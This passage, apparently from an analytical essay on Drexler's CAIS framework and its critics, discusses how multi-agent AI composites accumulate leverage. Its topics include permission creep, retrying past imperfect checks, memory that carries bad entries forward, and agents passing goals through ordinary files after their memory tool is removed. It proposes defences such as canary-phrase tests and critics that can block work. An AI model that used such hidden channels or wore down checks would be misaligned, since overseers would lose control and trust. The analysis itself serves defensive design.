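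Drexler also expects the subgoals in Bostrom's thesis to appear at the level of the whole system, as "tropisms", or tendencies that result from many local incentives without any component planning them. For example, operators tend to keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation, so the surviving systems look as though they were trying to survive. Systems acquire resources by providing valuable services, or sometimes by theft or fraud. Drexler compares this to an economy or an ecosystem, and thinks treating such tendencies as evidence of a single will would be a mistake.

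A role can accumulate leverage in the same way. Suppose a job stalls once a month because the orchestrator lacks some permission, and the owner grants it and never takes it back. After two years, the role has 24 extra permissions, even though every orchestrator that filled it was honest and none sought lasting power. An attacker who compromises one orchestrator for one job can then use all 24. A monthly review of old permissions would help, but looking for the component responsible would be pointless.

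### Whether every component can be dispensable

Drexler's later work relies more on the structure of the composite than on the limits of each component. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes "agency architectures", modelled on how institutions run large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other systems. Specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets, while others monitor the results. Drexler argues that this structure makes the whole trustworthy even if individual components aren't, because none of them is critical.

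The claim is best read as a design requirement. An operator could test it by compromising each component in turn and measuring its leverage. The web shop would probably fail this test, since it has only one orchestrator and one gateway.

Competing planners would reduce a biased planner's leverage. Suppose one of m planners is biased, and the chooser can't tell its plan from the honest ones and picks at random. The biased planner then has 1/m of the leverage it would have as the only planner. With four planners, leverage of 0.60 would fall to 0.15. It would be lower still if the chooser could recognise a biased plan, and higher if the chooser found the biased plan more attractive than the others.

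Someone or something must still hold the power to choose. Drexler gives it to people, but he observes in the same essay that orchestration has become central to AI development. If a model takes over the choice because that saves time, it becomes a critical component.

### Competition and the cost of forgetting

Ngo sums up his objection as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, and less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gives writing his own post as an example of a task that doesn't divide well, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. The centralised teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem in Minecraft, where splitting up connected work made the results worse.

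Shah also expected CAIS to come first and well-integrated systems to gradually replace it once developers had enough data and computing power. He based this on computer vision and language processing, where training one system on the whole task had come to work better than assembling one from parts that people designed.

Drexler answered by email, and Shah published excerpts in the comments. Drexler thought unified agents only seem simpler and more efficient because an opaque box hides their complexity. In his view, optimising a system for a bounded task also constrains what it does. Shah agreed about the opaque box and thought it reasonable to expect systems specialised for bounded tasks. He still worried about inner optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal.

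Neither side has clearly won since then. Large general models have replaced many specialised ones, as Shah expected, but developers often combine several runs of these models into composites, giving each run a separate role. A foundation model can be trained as a unified system and then used as a bounded service.

Competition could also remove the people who make the important choices. Ngo argues that a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's strategy. The remaining systems might then merge into one with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

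Persistent memory may be hard to give up for the same reason. Suppose a coder needs 30 minutes to learn its way around the web shop's code. Without memory, it spends those 30 minutes on every job. If its notes last for ten jobs, the average falls to 3 minutes per job, and if they last for a hundred, it falls to 18 seconds. A shop without any memory would be much slower than its rivals, but notes that expire after ten jobs would save 90% of the learning time. Competition therefore creates strong pressure to keep some memory, but much weaker pressure to keep it forever.

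Expiry works only if the new notes come from a run that hasn't seen the old ones. Otherwise, each run could copy a bad entry into the next set of notes indefinitely. Expiry also deletes useful warnings, such as the reviewer's note that a package broke the refunds page. It seems better to keep such warnings in a separate record that the coder can't edit.

Pooling experience, as Drexler prefers, can also reduce the need for local memory, because developers can test what a model learns centrally before releasing it. This works for skills that many customers need, such as fixing date bugs, but less well for one shop's private details, which may be too unusual or confidential to include in shared training data. Local memory is therefore "strictly optional" in a technical sense, but many businesses would lose a lot by going without it.

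### When the bounds do limit leverage

A narrower version of the inferred conclusion is still reasonable. A component has little leverage over later jobs if the composite meets these conditions:

- Each run starts from a state that earlier runs could not change, or that something independent has checked.
- The component can't keep retrying until it gets the result it prefers.
- Its plans, data and configurations expire or go through review before later runs use them.
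- At least one critic that can block its work doesn't share its model or rely only on its reports.

A bounded, episodic component can still have a great deal of leverage within its own job, and some of the results may be permanent. If the scaffold wipes the data store after each job, a coder that runs for two minutes can't use that store to influence next week's coder, but it can email customers' addresses to an outsider.

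The reliability of the checks limits lasting leverage. Suppose the only route from one job to the next is a saved state, and a check catches nine out of ten harmful changes and restores the honest version. The component's leverage over the next job through that state is at most 0.10. If each new occupant of the role tries again, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through in ten jobs is 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. If the operator removes the model from the role the first time the check catches it, the chance stays at 0.10 however many jobs follow.

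This requires whoever oversees the role to remember what happened. Drexler's preference for memory-free instances makes sense for workers, but applying it to their overseers' records would be a mistake.

A list of permissions is poor evidence that a composite meets these conditions. After Das and colleagues removed their agents' memory tool, the agents still passed on some goals through ordinary files. A better test would run the same later job repeatedly, half the time after an honest earlier job and half the time after a compromised one. If the chosen outcome never occurred in 300 trials after the compromised job, the leverage over the later job would probably be below 1%, though only for the goal and model tested.

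Operators can also check for unknown routes that carry information between runs. They could put a unique, harmless phrase in one run's context and search every later run's inputs for it. A match would show that information had crossed between episodes. The search has to include caches, code folders and software repositories as well as the official memory, since any of them can carry messages, as the repository did in July 2026.
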